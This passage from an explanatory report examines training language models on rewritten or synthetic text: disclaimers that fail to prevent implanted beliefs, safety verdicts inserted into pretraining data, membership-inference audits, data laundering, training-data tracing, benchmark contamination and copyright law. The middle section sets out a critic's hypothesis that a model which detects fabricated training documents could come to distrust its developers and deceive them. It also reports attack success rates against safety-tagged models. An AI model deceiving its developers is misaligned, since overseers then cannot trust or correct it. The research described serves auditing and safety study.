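The instruction to pretend probably worked because it gave the model another way to predict the text. The model could learn to follow the instruction when it was present, without changing its output at other times. Even this kind of mark fully prevented the belief only in conversations, and at the top of ordinary documents it weakened the belief but didn't reliably prevent it.

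These results suggest that the label "Edited by a language model" may not stop a model from attributing the softened remark to the mill owner. The remark is plausible, and plausible falsehoods were the ones that models learned despite the disclaimers. However, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, and a warning might have more effect on a claim that appears only once.

Models also have trouble with labels they can see while answering. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents labelled with sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan fiction site. When the only relevant document was untrustworthy, the models were supposed to say they didn't know. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy claim almost every time. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one.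 The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned before answering did best, so current models may do better. Still, a label seems more useful when the model also has a more reliable version to choose.

#### Why the results differ

In the first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, training pushed the model to learn what the tags meant, because using a definition with the unreliable tag made it worse at predicting the answers. Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers were true, but ignoring them did not make their model's predictions worse. Every document went on to assert the false claim after the disclaimer, and rejecting the claim did not improve predictions on any other text in the training mix.

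The amount of repetition also differs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used short definitions of thousands of aliases, which makes it possible to detect a slight difference in learning. A model trained on 20 million tokens about a single claim may learn it so thoroughly that such a difference is no longer detectable.

If this explanation is right, adding a label to every rewritten page will do little unless the corpus also shows what the label implies. A developer could include both the original and the rewritten version of some pages, each labelled, along with questions about what the author wrote and answers that match only the original. The model would then predict the answers better if it relied on the pages labelled as originals. It might do the same with new pages, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did with new definitions, but none of these experiments tested a label for rewriting.

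### Adding judgments to intact text

Developers who want safer training text can insert warnings without changing the wording. Besides rewriting text, Maini and colleagues inserted a tag at random points in harmful passages, so that the model would learn to predict the tag near harmful text. When the trained model writes an answer, a program called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and favours those after which the model is unlikely to predict the tag.

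Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Safe Data* that a randomly placed tag may come before the harmful words, so it can't act as a judgment on what the model has just read. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier rates each segment, and the method inserts a label after it, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. After an "Unsafe" label, it also inserts the end-of-document marker, which teaches the model to stop there. The model also learns to label its own writing this way.

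They compared the approaches in an invented world of drugs and their effects. The model could learn what a drug does, but they counted it as harmful to name a drug that would cause a given injury. They attacked each model by writing the first words of its answer for it, and separately by giving it some further, harmless training:

| Treatment of the harmful statements | Success when attackers began the answer | Success after further training |
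|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, with verdicts added to the rest | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the harmful statements was not enough, because the model could infer the harmful answers from the harmless facts. The poor result for rewriting may not apply to other kinds of rewriting or to larger models, because Li and colleagues used a fixed template that called the injury dangerous and a model with only 135 million parameters. The best method in this test also removed the harmful statements, so the test doesn't show that verdicts can protect a model trained on those statements.

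They also tried the method on real web pages, training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for a model that was trained on the verdicts only after pretraining, but it raised a few more false alarms. The protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. When outsiders could train it on harmful examples and change how it ran, the success rate of attacks rose from 7% to 79.5%.

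Inserted verdicts have an advantage for historians because anyone can remove them and recover the source text. A warning after the Duluth postcard's caption would have preserved the details about the city, the year and the souvenir trade.

A classifier couldn't reliably add "Original" and "Rewritten" labels in the same way. It can often tell from a passage alone whether the passage is dangerous, but nothing in the words "a serious mistake" shows that the mill owner wrote something else. The developer has to record the change when the rewriting happens, and can then copy it from the outside record into the text.

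### Whether models could come to distrust their developers

Some researchers worry that unmarked synthetic text could affect a model's attitude to the people who made it. The dispute began with alignment pretraining, which adds invented documents about well-behaved AI to the corpus. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. More synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while documents about well-behaved AI made them misbehave less. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls the harmful case "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which agents learn bad behaviour from depictions of AI behaving badly.

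In 2026 a critic argued that the invented documents could backfire as models become more capable. Models are good at inferring where a text comes from, and these documents would stand out because nothing else in the corpus refers to them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results suggest that a model may store such text differently from genuine text. Later training that gives the model a personality may then draw on a familiar story that fits, in which someone discovers that his world is fabricated and turns on the people who built it. A model with this personality might deceive its developers. The critic therefore favoured honest datasets and teaching ethical principles openly, as Anthropic's published constitution for Claude does, without changing the model's picture of the world.

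Defenders of the method replied that there was no direct evidence for any of this. They saw no reason why a model should resent being given a good start more than ordinary training, which also changes its behaviour deliberately. They added that developers could tell the model that the documents are synthetic stories and explain what they are for. They also argued that a model would have to notice the fabrication while still learning from the documents, or recall them in detail later. By then it would have read many other kinds of synthetic text and would have little reason to single these out.

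The defenders also cited Slocum and colleagues, whose appendix has two more relevant results. Before training, their model rated many of the false documents as obviously machine-written, but it came to believe them anyway. In another test, they first trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the technique for implanting beliefs, but this didn't make the technique any less effective.

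The critic answered that the scales are very different, counting 11 billion tokens of synthetic text in alignment pretraining, against 20 million for each of Slocum and colleagues' facts and perhaps 2 million in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. Llama 3.3 70B already represents blatant falsehoods differently from genuine knowledge, and a larger model with a more coherent picture of the world might do the same with fabricated documents that look plausible today. The critic agreed that the evidence was weak and welcomed the idea of telling the model.

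The point about scale is fair and makes the smaller experiments less informative, but it doesn't show that distrust would follow. Those experiments also measured whether a model believes a claim, not how it regards its developer. A model could easily recognize that a document is false and have no further reaction to it. Telling the model is therefore a sensible precaution, although the failed disclaimers suggest that it won't stop the model from believing what the documents say.

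The argument applies only partly to rewritten text. Other documents don't mention an invented document, but they may mention a rewritten letter, which has a real author and date, so a model would find it harder to detect the rewriting from a lack of references. It could still detect the rewriting if one copy of the letter has "a wicked folly" and another has "a serious mistake". A rewriter's uniform style across millions of supposedly independent pages would be another clue.

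The purpose of the rewriting probably matters too. The critic worried less about synthetic text that only teaches skills, because it doesn't interfere with the model's beliefs about the world. Tidying the prose of a tutorial is close to this kind of text. The critic's concern applies more directly to softening the record of a lynching, or deleting what a developer considers errors from an encyclopedia, because these edits deliberately change what the model will believe happened.

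Labeling a revision also takes more information than labeling fiction. A short note is enough to mark a story as invented, but a note on an altered letter would have to include the original words.

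## Tracing and auditing a model trained on rewritten text

An audit of a language model checks what went into its training or where its answers come from. Suppose that an archive publishes the mill owner's letter, and a developer trains only on the altered copy. The archive, a historian, a company that tests models and the developer's own staff might all want an audit, but they would ask different questions:

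| Question | What the auditor needs | What unmarked rewriting takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this work? | The work, similar unused texts and the model's probabilities | The wording to test |
| Which document supports this answer? | A searchable copy of the training data | The link from a rewritten page to its source |
| Did test questions leak into the training data? | The questions and the training data | The shared strings of words that reveal a copy |
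| Can the developer find and remove everything that came from a document? | A list of the texts derived from it | The list |

### Testing whether a developer used a work

A model usually predicts its training documents a little better than other text. A membership test measures this with the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. The loss is lower when the model predicts better. The auditor needs to compare it with the loss on similar texts that the developer can't have used, because a plain business letter will usually have a lower loss than a page of chemistry even if the developer used neither.

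Suppose the archive published four letters and kept four similar ones back. With invented numbers, the losses might be:

| What the developer trained on | Published letters | Letters kept back | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published letters | 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 | 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 3.1 | 0.65 |
| Only paraphrases of them | 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.2 | 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 3.1 | 0.05 |

The gap almost disappears in the second row, because training on "a serious mistake" does little to make "a wicked folly" more predictable. Researchers often summarise such results with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen used text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unused one. In the first row, the published letter has the lower loss in all 16 possible pairs of a published and an unpublished letter, so the AUC is 1. In the second row, it has the lower loss in only 9 of the 16, so the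 AUC is 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, found a similar collapse in a real model. They fine-tuned Llama 2, training the finished model further on a small set of Wikipedia articles, and the loss test had an AUC of 1.000. They then fine-tuned the model on versions of the articles that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style, and the AUC for the original articles fell to 0.539. The AUCs of four other membership tests fell to between 0.521 and 0.603.

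They call this data laundering and have in mind a developer who wants to hide which data it used. A developer who rewrites pages to improve them would also weaken the test, unintentionally and perhaps by less, since lyrics are an extreme change of style.

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tried less drastic rewriting. They had a language model write three paraphrases of each prose passage and kept the one that best combined similar meaning with different words. They left headings, citations and code unchanged. When they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, paraphrasing lowered the average AUC of eight tests from 0.66–0.69, depending on the source of the text, to 0.56–0.60. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the average stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 even with paraphrases. Paraphrasing therefore doesn't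 remove every trace, but the researchers argue that it shifts the scores too much for an auditor to choose a dependable cut-off.

Their model seemed to retain the content. On 325 questions about the texts, it scored 52.8 after training on paraphrases, 49.5 after training on the originals and 47.8 without training on either. However, training on the originals raised the score by less than two points, so the test is a weak measure of what the model learned.

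#### The test is already weak after pretraining

All these models were fine-tuned on the texts, and in fine-tuning a few documents can have a large effect. In pretraining, they are a tiny share of trillions of tokens. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this dilution by mixing sets of 500 unaltered documents into further training of a small model, Pythia 410M. With 500 million tokens of other text, the best membership test had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.85 on three kinds of documents. With five billion, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.55.

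Several current models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, over 2,000 times as many. An author whose book appeared once in such a corpus would probably learn nothing from this kind of test, even if the developer had not rewritten the book. Membership tests work best on text that appeared repeatedly or late in a model's training, and rewriting weakens them most on that text.

### Guessing how the developer rewrote the text

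If the model learned a lyrical version of an article, an auditor could test it with a lyrical version too. Li, Ye and colleagues developed synthesis data reversion to find a suitable style when the developer hasn't disclosed one. The method searches for an instruction that makes a second language model produce text similar enough to the developer's to restore the gap in loss, but it doesn't recover the developer's text itself.

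The search begins with 23 broad kinds of text, such as news, instructions and lyrics. For each kind, the second model rewrites some opening sentences from the owner's documents, and the auditor measures how confidently the suspect model continues them. A model trained on lyrical rewrites should be more confident after a lyrical opening than after a recipe-like one. The auditor keeps the five most promising kinds, rewrites the owner's documents and the unused comparison texts in each style, and chooses the style that best separates the two sets.

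Next, the auditor refines the instruction. The suspect model continues the first sentence of a rewrite, and the second model suggests how to change the instruction so that it would have produced this continuation. For example, if the suspect model writes denser imagery, the second model might suggest adding "use vivid imagery". The auditor keeps a suggestion only if it improves the separation.

Li, Ye and colleagues tested the method on three models, including with rewriting instructions that fit none of the 23 kinds. These are the average results of the loss test in that harder case:

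| Suspect model | AUC before | AUC after | Used texts identified, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9.2%, 22.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.644 | 0.712 | 11.5%, 20.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.645 | 0.736 | 11.1%, 26.9% |

The last column uses a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of unused texts, and even the best result there is poor evidence about a single document. If an owner suspects 1,000 texts and the developer used 100 of them, the test on Llama 2 would flag about 27 of the used texts and 45 of the unused ones. A collection is easier to test as a whole. Small differences in loss add up across many documents, so an archive with thousands of letters has a better chance of detecting use than heirs with a single letter.

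A search that keeps whatever best separates two sets could find a difference by chance. To check for this, the researchers ran the search on models that had not trained on the owner's texts in any form, and the AUC stayed near 0.5. The method also worked when GPT-4o did the rewriting and the auditor used Claude or DeepSeek, so the auditor doesn't need to know which model the developer used to rewrite the texts.

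The method needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and comparison texts of the same kind that the developer certainly didn't use. The results varied with the source of the text. On posts from the discussion site Hacker News, the share of used texts it identified rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%. All three suspect models date from 2023, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on the pretraining data of a current model.

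### When the rewriter changes only a few words

A light edit has nearly the opposite effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied news articles that appear on several websites in slightly different versions. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on one version of each article, then tested whether another version, which was not in the data, would be flagged as training data. At a cut-off meant to flag 1% of absent articles, the test flagged 99.7% of these absent versions. When the training data instead contained a paraphrase in different words, a cut-off meant to flag 5% of absent articles flagged 10%.

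The near-duplicates shared at least half of all the five-token sequences found in either version. An altered copy of the mill owner's letter would easily qualify. If the letter has 200 tokens and each word is one token, it has 196 five-token sequences. Changing "wicked folly" to "serious mistake" replaces six of them, so the two versions share 190 of 202 sequences in total, or 94%.

So a membership test on the genuine letter could come out positive even though the model was trained only on the altered one. The archive would correctly conclude that the developer had used some version of the letter, but would not learn that this version contained a false quotation. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors claim only that a model was trained on something closely related to the text they tested, unless they can rule out near-duplicates.

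An auditor who has both versions can do better. In a second experiment, using Wikipedia passages, Liu and colleagues trained comparison models on the related passages, some with the exact passage and some without it. They could then tell almost perfectly whether a model had been trained on the exact passage, because that passage leaves an extra trace. The archive can't make this comparison because it doesn't know how the developer changed the letter.

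#### Which items did the developer rewrite?

Refinement provenance inference is a related test of whether the developer rewrote an item before training on it, assuming the item was in the training data. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on maths questions and programming tasks in *Refinement Provenance Inference*. They had GPT-4o or a version of Llama 3 reword the questions for clarity, leaving the answers unchanged, and then fine-tuned models on data in which half the questions were original and half were rewritten.

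To test a model, the researchers gave it a question followed by the correct answer and measured how well it predicted each token of the answer. They recorded the loss, how often the correct token was among the model's top candidates, how far the top candidate was ahead of the next, and how much fine-tuning had changed these figures. They also fine-tuned their own model on a similar mixture, in which they knew which questions were rewrites, and trained a classifier to distinguish those questions from the rest. The classifier worked well on other models, even when a different language model had done the rewriting.

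This is encouraging because it suggests that rewriting leaves a trace in the trained model that doesn't depend on one rewriter's style. But an auditor would need to know that the item was used, and to have the suspect model's probabilities and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The classifier also only labels an item "original" or "rewritten", so it wouldn't show that a rewriter had changed an insult to a polite objection.

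### Watermarks placed by the owner

An owner who expects unauthorised use of a text can add a data watermark before publishing it. The watermark is a pattern intended to make a model trained on the text detectable later.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the visible words unchanged. The text's owner inserts invisible Unicode characters between the words, with one sequence serving as a cue and another as its reply. To audit a model, the owner sends it text containing the cue and checks whether the output contains the reply.

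The owner chooses the watermark at random from a set, often about 100, and keeps the rest unused. With a set of 100, the probability that the model produces the chosen reply more often than any other by luck is at most 1 in 100. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 documents each, of which 40 or 60 carried a watermark, and detected 29 of 30 watermarks. In more than 100,000 trials, no unused reply appeared.

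The invisible characters survived six standard pipelines for cleaning web text, but those pipelines don't rewrite the words. A rewriter generates new tokens and is unlikely to reproduce characters that look like noise. Li, Eichler and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing can defeat their method and leave testing this to later work.

Shetty and colleagues put the watermark in the wording instead. A large language model writes ten paraphrases of each document. A second model, which has not been trained on any of them, scores how predictable each one is, focusing on the most surprising tokens. The owner publishes a paraphrase whose score is close to the original's and keeps the original private. If a developer trains a model on the published version, that version should become more predictable to the model relative to the private one. The owner tests for this by comparing the two versions'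 scores under the suspect model with their scores under the scoring model.

This method still worked after further training on five billion tokens, where ordinary membership tests had failed. With 500 documents from each of four sources, the probability of getting results at least as strong by chance was 2 × 10⁻¹² or less when the model had been trained on the documents. It was 0.003 or more when the model had not, above the researchers' cut-off of 0.0001. They needed at least 100 to 150 documents for a significant result.

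Shetty and colleagues didn't test whether the signal survives when the developer paraphrases the documents again. The signal consists of the owner's choice of words, so thorough paraphrasing would probably remove most of it. Ertan and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing let developers evade watermarks of this kind.

The method also requires owners to publish a paraphrase instead of their original text. Human judges gave 48% of the paraphrases five out of five for preserving the meaning, and nearly all of the rest scored at least four. That may be acceptable for product descriptions, but an archive that used the method would itself be changing texts without marking the changes.

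An owner could instead insert an invented fact into the text and later ask the model about it. A faithful rewriter should preserve the invented fact because it cannot distinguish it from the rest of the content. This might be the kind of watermark most likely to survive rewriting, but it would also mislead human readers.

### Finding the document behind an answer

A historian who gets the quotation "a serious mistake" from a model may want to see the document it came from. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds such documents for the OLMo models by searching trillions of tokens of their public training data for exact matches to a model's answer. The search usually finishes within 4.5 seconds.

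*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes the steps of a closely related program. At each token of the answer, the program looks for the longest string starting there that also occurs in the training data, and discards any string that lies inside a longer one. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each string. A low product means the string is made of rare words and is less likely to have matched by coincidence. Finally, it retrieves documents that contain the rarest strings.

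OLMoTrace also merges overlapping matches for display. If one document contains "the strike was a wicked" and another contains "a wicked folly", it can highlight "the strike was a wicked folly" as one passage, even if no document contains the whole phrase. Anyone using it to check a quotation therefore has to open the documents.

Rewriting causes different problems depending on what the historian searches for. If he traces "a serious mistake", the program may take him to the rewritten letter. This is the right training document, but the quotation in it has been changed and the change isn't marked. If he has the genuine letter and searches for "a wicked folly", he may find nothing and conclude that the developer never used the letter.

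Small differences between an answer and its source also break long matches into short ones. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, leaving short fragments that occurred in many programs. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a method that compares sets of small fingerprints without requiring one continuous match. (The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true source.) On passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a new name, OLMoTrace did better.

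#### Matching facts instead of words

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a harder test for methods that trace facts. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, so no other source could explain a correct answer. They also made several variants of the articles:

- Paraphrases keep the facts but change the wording and structure.
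- Some new documents put the facts needed for an answer in a different context.
- "Anti-documents" keep the subject, the style and much of the wording but delete or change those facts.

They trained nine models on this collection and asked them short questions about the articles. A tracing method then had to rank the documents by how well they supported each answer. The main measure is Recall@10, the percentage of answers with at least one correct document in the top ten.

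The best of eleven standard search methods, chosen separately for each model and style of question, averaged 37.3. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier raised the average to 52.2 by training a small network to match answers with documents, using the target model's internal numbers as well as the text. They included anti-documents as wrong examples in the training so that the network would learn to match facts and not just topics. The improvement was largest when role-play or irrelevant text surrounded the question. For indirect questions, the score rose only from 12.0 to 17.7.

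A method based on word overlap scored almost zero. The comparison is a little unfair, because the method measures what share of all the words in two texts they have in common, and an answer of a few words can only have a small share in common with a whole article.

The anti-documents model a bad rewrite well. A letter with an altered quotation, for example, has the right author, date and subject but no longer supports the true answer. The network's success suggests that an auditor can learn to notice such differences. However, the researchers had to train the network on answers whose true sources they knew, and a developer without a record of its rewriting would have few such examples.

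The measure also counts a paraphrase as a correct source. That makes sense for finding where a model learned something, but it doesn't help the historian get from the paraphrase to the original. If the developer never included the original in the collection, it can't appear in any ranking of the collection. And a method that misses the source nearly half the time among 3,537 articles might do much worse in a real corpus of billions of documents.

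### Leaked test questions

Companies use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to compare models. If the questions are in the training data, a model may score well because it was trained on them. Developers therefore search the training data for copies of the questions before training a model.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical search for test items in training data. The developers look for eight consecutive tokens shared by a test item and a training document, extend the match as far as it goes, and remove documents with an overlap score of 0.85 or more. They acknowledge that this won't find paraphrased or translated items.

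Suppose a benchmark contains this question: *A mill employs 400 weavers at 12 shillings a week. How much does the owner pay in wages each week?* A rewriter might turn a page that quotes it into a worksheet with this version: *If 400 weavers each earn 12 shillings weekly, what is the mill's weekly wage bill?* The answer is still 4,800 shillings, but the search would find nothing because the longest phrase the two questions share has only two words.

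Translation has the same effect. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus that its developers machine-translated into 36 languages. They check the corpus for benchmark text by matching strings of 8 to 13 words or word parts, but note that a translated question can escape this kind of search and still raise a model's score.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for reworded test questions in all the data used in the later stages of training Olmo 3 and in 1% of its pretraining data. They compared texts by meaning and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, had at least one equivalent in the data, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. They then ran several developers' published decontamination methods on these matches,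 and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

This doesn't show that rewriting put the questions there. One of the MBPP exercises is to flatten a nested list, which thousands of programmers must have written about on their own. Spiesberger and colleagues count any text that sets the same task as a match, so many of their matches would exist even in a corpus no one had rewritten. The study does show that the usual searches miss almost all text that shares a task but not its wording, and a rewriter can produce such text in bulk.

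Even rare matches could affect benchmark scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four training items in 10,000 were equivalents of test questions. They fine-tuned models on data with the same proportion of reworded questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and scores on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. The experiment tested a hypothetical leak, because they had found no MuSR equivalents in the Olmo 3 data.

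A developer can avoid part of the problem by searching the source texts before rewriting them. A search for the question about the weavers would have found the page that quoted it word for word. If the developer has already rewritten the page, a record linking each worksheet to its source page would let them remove both.

### Removing everything that came from a document

A developer may have to remove a document because its owner objects, it contains private information, or it turns out to be forged. Deleting the original is easy, but its rewrites stay in the corpus, and another program may have paraphrased them in turn.

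Deduplication software can't replace a list. Liu and colleagues deleted articles that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences with another article, then retrained their model. Less similar versions stayed in the data, and the membership test still flagged at least 92% of the articles that remained only in such a version. The software would miss thorough paraphrases even more easily.

A search by meaning can find more, but it takes a lot of computation and its results need checking. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight powerful processors to prepare 260 gigabytes of text, a small part of one corpus. They then had to separate texts with the same content from texts on the same subject. Among the most similar pairs, 60% to 85% were real matches, so deleting everything above the cut-off would also have removed many documents that did not match. Their language-model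 judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces matches in which the training text covered only part of the test problem.

The more rewrites a document has, the more likely a search is to miss at least one. If a search finds each of four rewrites with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it finds all four with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

Cleaning the corpus doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer would have to train a new model or try to suppress the content with further training. An owner who wanted to check the result would again need a membership test. A low score on the original wording would prove little, because the score might have been low before the removal too.

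### An auditor with a record of the rewriting

Now suppose that the developer kept a table linking every source text to its rewrites and gave an auditor access to it:

| Question | Outside auditor | Auditor with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this work? | Estimates it from the model's probabilities | Looks up the work |
| Which document supports this answer? | Finds the rewritten page at best | Follows the link and compares it with the original |
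| Did test questions leak? | Searches for similar wording | Searches the sources, then removes their rewrites |
| Is everything derived from the document gone? | Cannot confirm it | Checks that each listed text is gone |

The table replaces four difficult inferences with ordinary database searches. It also makes those inferences easier when they are still necessary. An auditor who has the rewritten letter can test the model on the exact wording the developer used, without guessing the style.

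A table can be incomplete or false, and a developer with something to hide would leave out the most embarrassing entries. An auditor could check a sample by comparing the model's loss on listed rewrites with its loss on similar rewrites that the developer had kept out of training. If the model predicted the listed rewrites no better than the others, the table could be wrong, or the model could have seen too much other text for the test to work. Comparing the table directly with the stored corpus would be more reliable, if the developer allowed it.

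Even a complete table shows only that the altered letter was in the training data. The model might have taken "a serious mistake" from another document or produced it without any source. Finding the document that influenced an answer still requires a method such as those in *DataDignity*. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier warn that a document's high rank is evidence that it supports an answer, but doesn't prove that it caused the answer.

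### Less copying and less exposure

A developer might reply that rewriting is supposed to make some of these tests fail, and that weaker membership tests are a benefit. A model trained only on a paraphrase of a novel is less likely to recite the novel. A membership test that lets an author check whether a developer used her book could also let a stranger check whether a hospital used a patient's record.

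In one version of their experiment, Ertan and colleagues also removed names, numbers and dates from the paraphrases. When they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, this lowered the average AUC to between 0.52 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Someone who had a patient's record could then learn very little about whether it was in the training data.

Paraphrasing alone gives limited privacy protection. A faithful rewrite of a medical letter keeps the patient's name and diagnosis, and a model trained on it can reveal the diagnosis without repeating a sentence from the letter. Synthesis data reversion also recovered part of the signal that a text was in the training data, and a stranger can use this method as easily as the text's author can.

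Text that no longer resembles any particular record can also leak information. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic records written by a model fine-tuned on private ones. Their membership tests used only the synthetic text, not the model, and could still detect which records had been in the fine-tuning data. A rewriter works directly from the record and is meant to preserve its content, so it has even more opportunity to pass on private details.

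Removing the details works better, but it conflicts with attribution. Names and dates can identify a patient, but they can also show who called a strike "a wicked folly", and when. A developer could sensibly remove them from medical records and keep them in published letters, but would need to know which kind of document each rewrite came from.

Developers can record the changes without losing any of these benefits, because the model doesn't train on a record kept outside the training text. But if that record includes original medical letters, someone could steal them. For such documents, the developer could delete the original and keep only an identifier linked to the rewrites. Nobody could then check the rewrites for accuracy, but if the patient asked the hospital to withdraw the letter, the developer could still find every text that came from it.

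## Copyright, licence terms and the law on altered quotations

The mill owner's letter can't illustrate much copyright law, because US copyright has expired in everything published before 1931. Suppose that a historian publishes an article about the mill in an online magazine in 2024. She quotes the letter, in which the owner calls the strike of 1911 "a wicked folly". She also interviews the mill's last manager, who is still alive. He says of wages in the years before it closed, "We paid what little we could."

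A developer downloads the article and has a model rewrite it for training. In the new version, the mill owner calls the strike "a serious mistake" and the manager says, "We paid as little as we could." The historian may have a copyright claim, unless she sold her rights to the magazine, and in some countries she also has moral rights in her work and her name. The manager may have claims under defamation and data protection law. The mill owner has almost no legal protection because he is dead.

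### From download to answer

| Step | What the developer does | US rights it may touch |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Downloads and stores the article | Reproduction |
| Rewriting | Has a model write a new version and stores it | Reproduction and adaptation; if the historian's name disappears, the ban on removing it |
| Training | Copies the new version again while adjusting the model | Reproduction |
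| Output | Lets the model answer the public | Reproduction, adaptation, and distribution or display, if the answer is close enough to the article |

Section 106 of the US copyright statute gives the owner the exclusive rights to reproduce a work and to prepare derivative works, such as translations, abridgments and revisions. Both rights apply even if the text stays on a company's server and nobody else reads it. A developer who rewrites a work for a training corpus therefore needs the owner's permission, an exception such as fair use, or an argument that the new version takes nothing that copyright protects.

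Courts disagree about whether a trained model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Even on the Munich court's reasoning, it would be hard to call a model a copy of the historian's article if it was trained only on a loose rewrite and could not reproduce her sentences.

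### Facts, ideas and close paraphrase

Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the facts and ideas expressed. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from a rival's telephone directory, despite the work the rival had put into collecting them. A developer can argue that a rewriter does something similar when it restates an article's facts in new words.

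The argument is strong when the rewrite takes only facts, as in a maths problem of the FinePhrase kind built from the number of weavers and their weekly wage. It is much weaker for a paraphrase that follows the article sentence by sentence. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Nichols v. Universal* (1930) that copyright can't be limited to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

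*Salinger v. Random House* (1987) shows how close a paraphrase can come to copying. The biographer Ian Hamilton had quoted from J. D. Salinger's unpublished letters, and when Salinger objected, he replaced many of the quotations with paraphrases. Salinger had written that a presidential candidate looked like a man who makes his wife keep a scrapbook for him. In Hamilton's version, the wife kept an album of press cuttings. The federal appeals court in New York held that paraphrases like this still took Salinger's expression, and it blocked the book. Hamilton was free to report the facts in the letters, the judges explained, even if the result was a more pedestrian sentence. (The letters being unpublished also counted heavily against him. Congress later made clear that this alone doesn't rule out fair use.)

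A rewrite that passes *RePro*'s checks on meaning, layout and length may follow the historian's order and choice of details closely enough to be an adaptation. A looser version is safer under copyright law but more likely to misreport her. Copyright gives a developer little reason to reword quotations, though, because the historian doesn't own the mill owner's words and reproducing a short quotation is usually lawful anyway.

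Even a rewrite that contains only facts starts with a complete copy of the article. The rewrite can avoid infringement because copyright doesn't protect facts, but the initial copy needs a separate defence, such as fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed a company to copy whole game programs as fair use because it had no other way to study the parts that copyright doesn't protect.

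### Fair use for AI training

Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. Section 107 of the statute lists four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. Courts often ask whether the purpose is "transformative", meaning that it differs enough from the original's purpose.

The first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, and it involved rewritten text. The defendant, a start-up called ROSS, had built a legal search engine that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026)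 describes how a contractor prepared about 25,000 memos to train the system. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the contractor rated from "great" to "irrelevant". To save effort, the drafters based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

The trial judge compared a batch of 2,830 headnotes with the opinions they summarised and with the questions. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that he thought no reasonable juror could deny the copying. The same comparison would work for the historian's article, because a rewrite that resembles her wording much more than her sources probably came from her wording.

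Montgomery-Reeves and two other Third Circuit judges held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that the use was not fair because ROSS used them for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS did not contest on appeal that the contractor had copied the headnotes, so the judges did not decide how much rewording would have avoided infringement.

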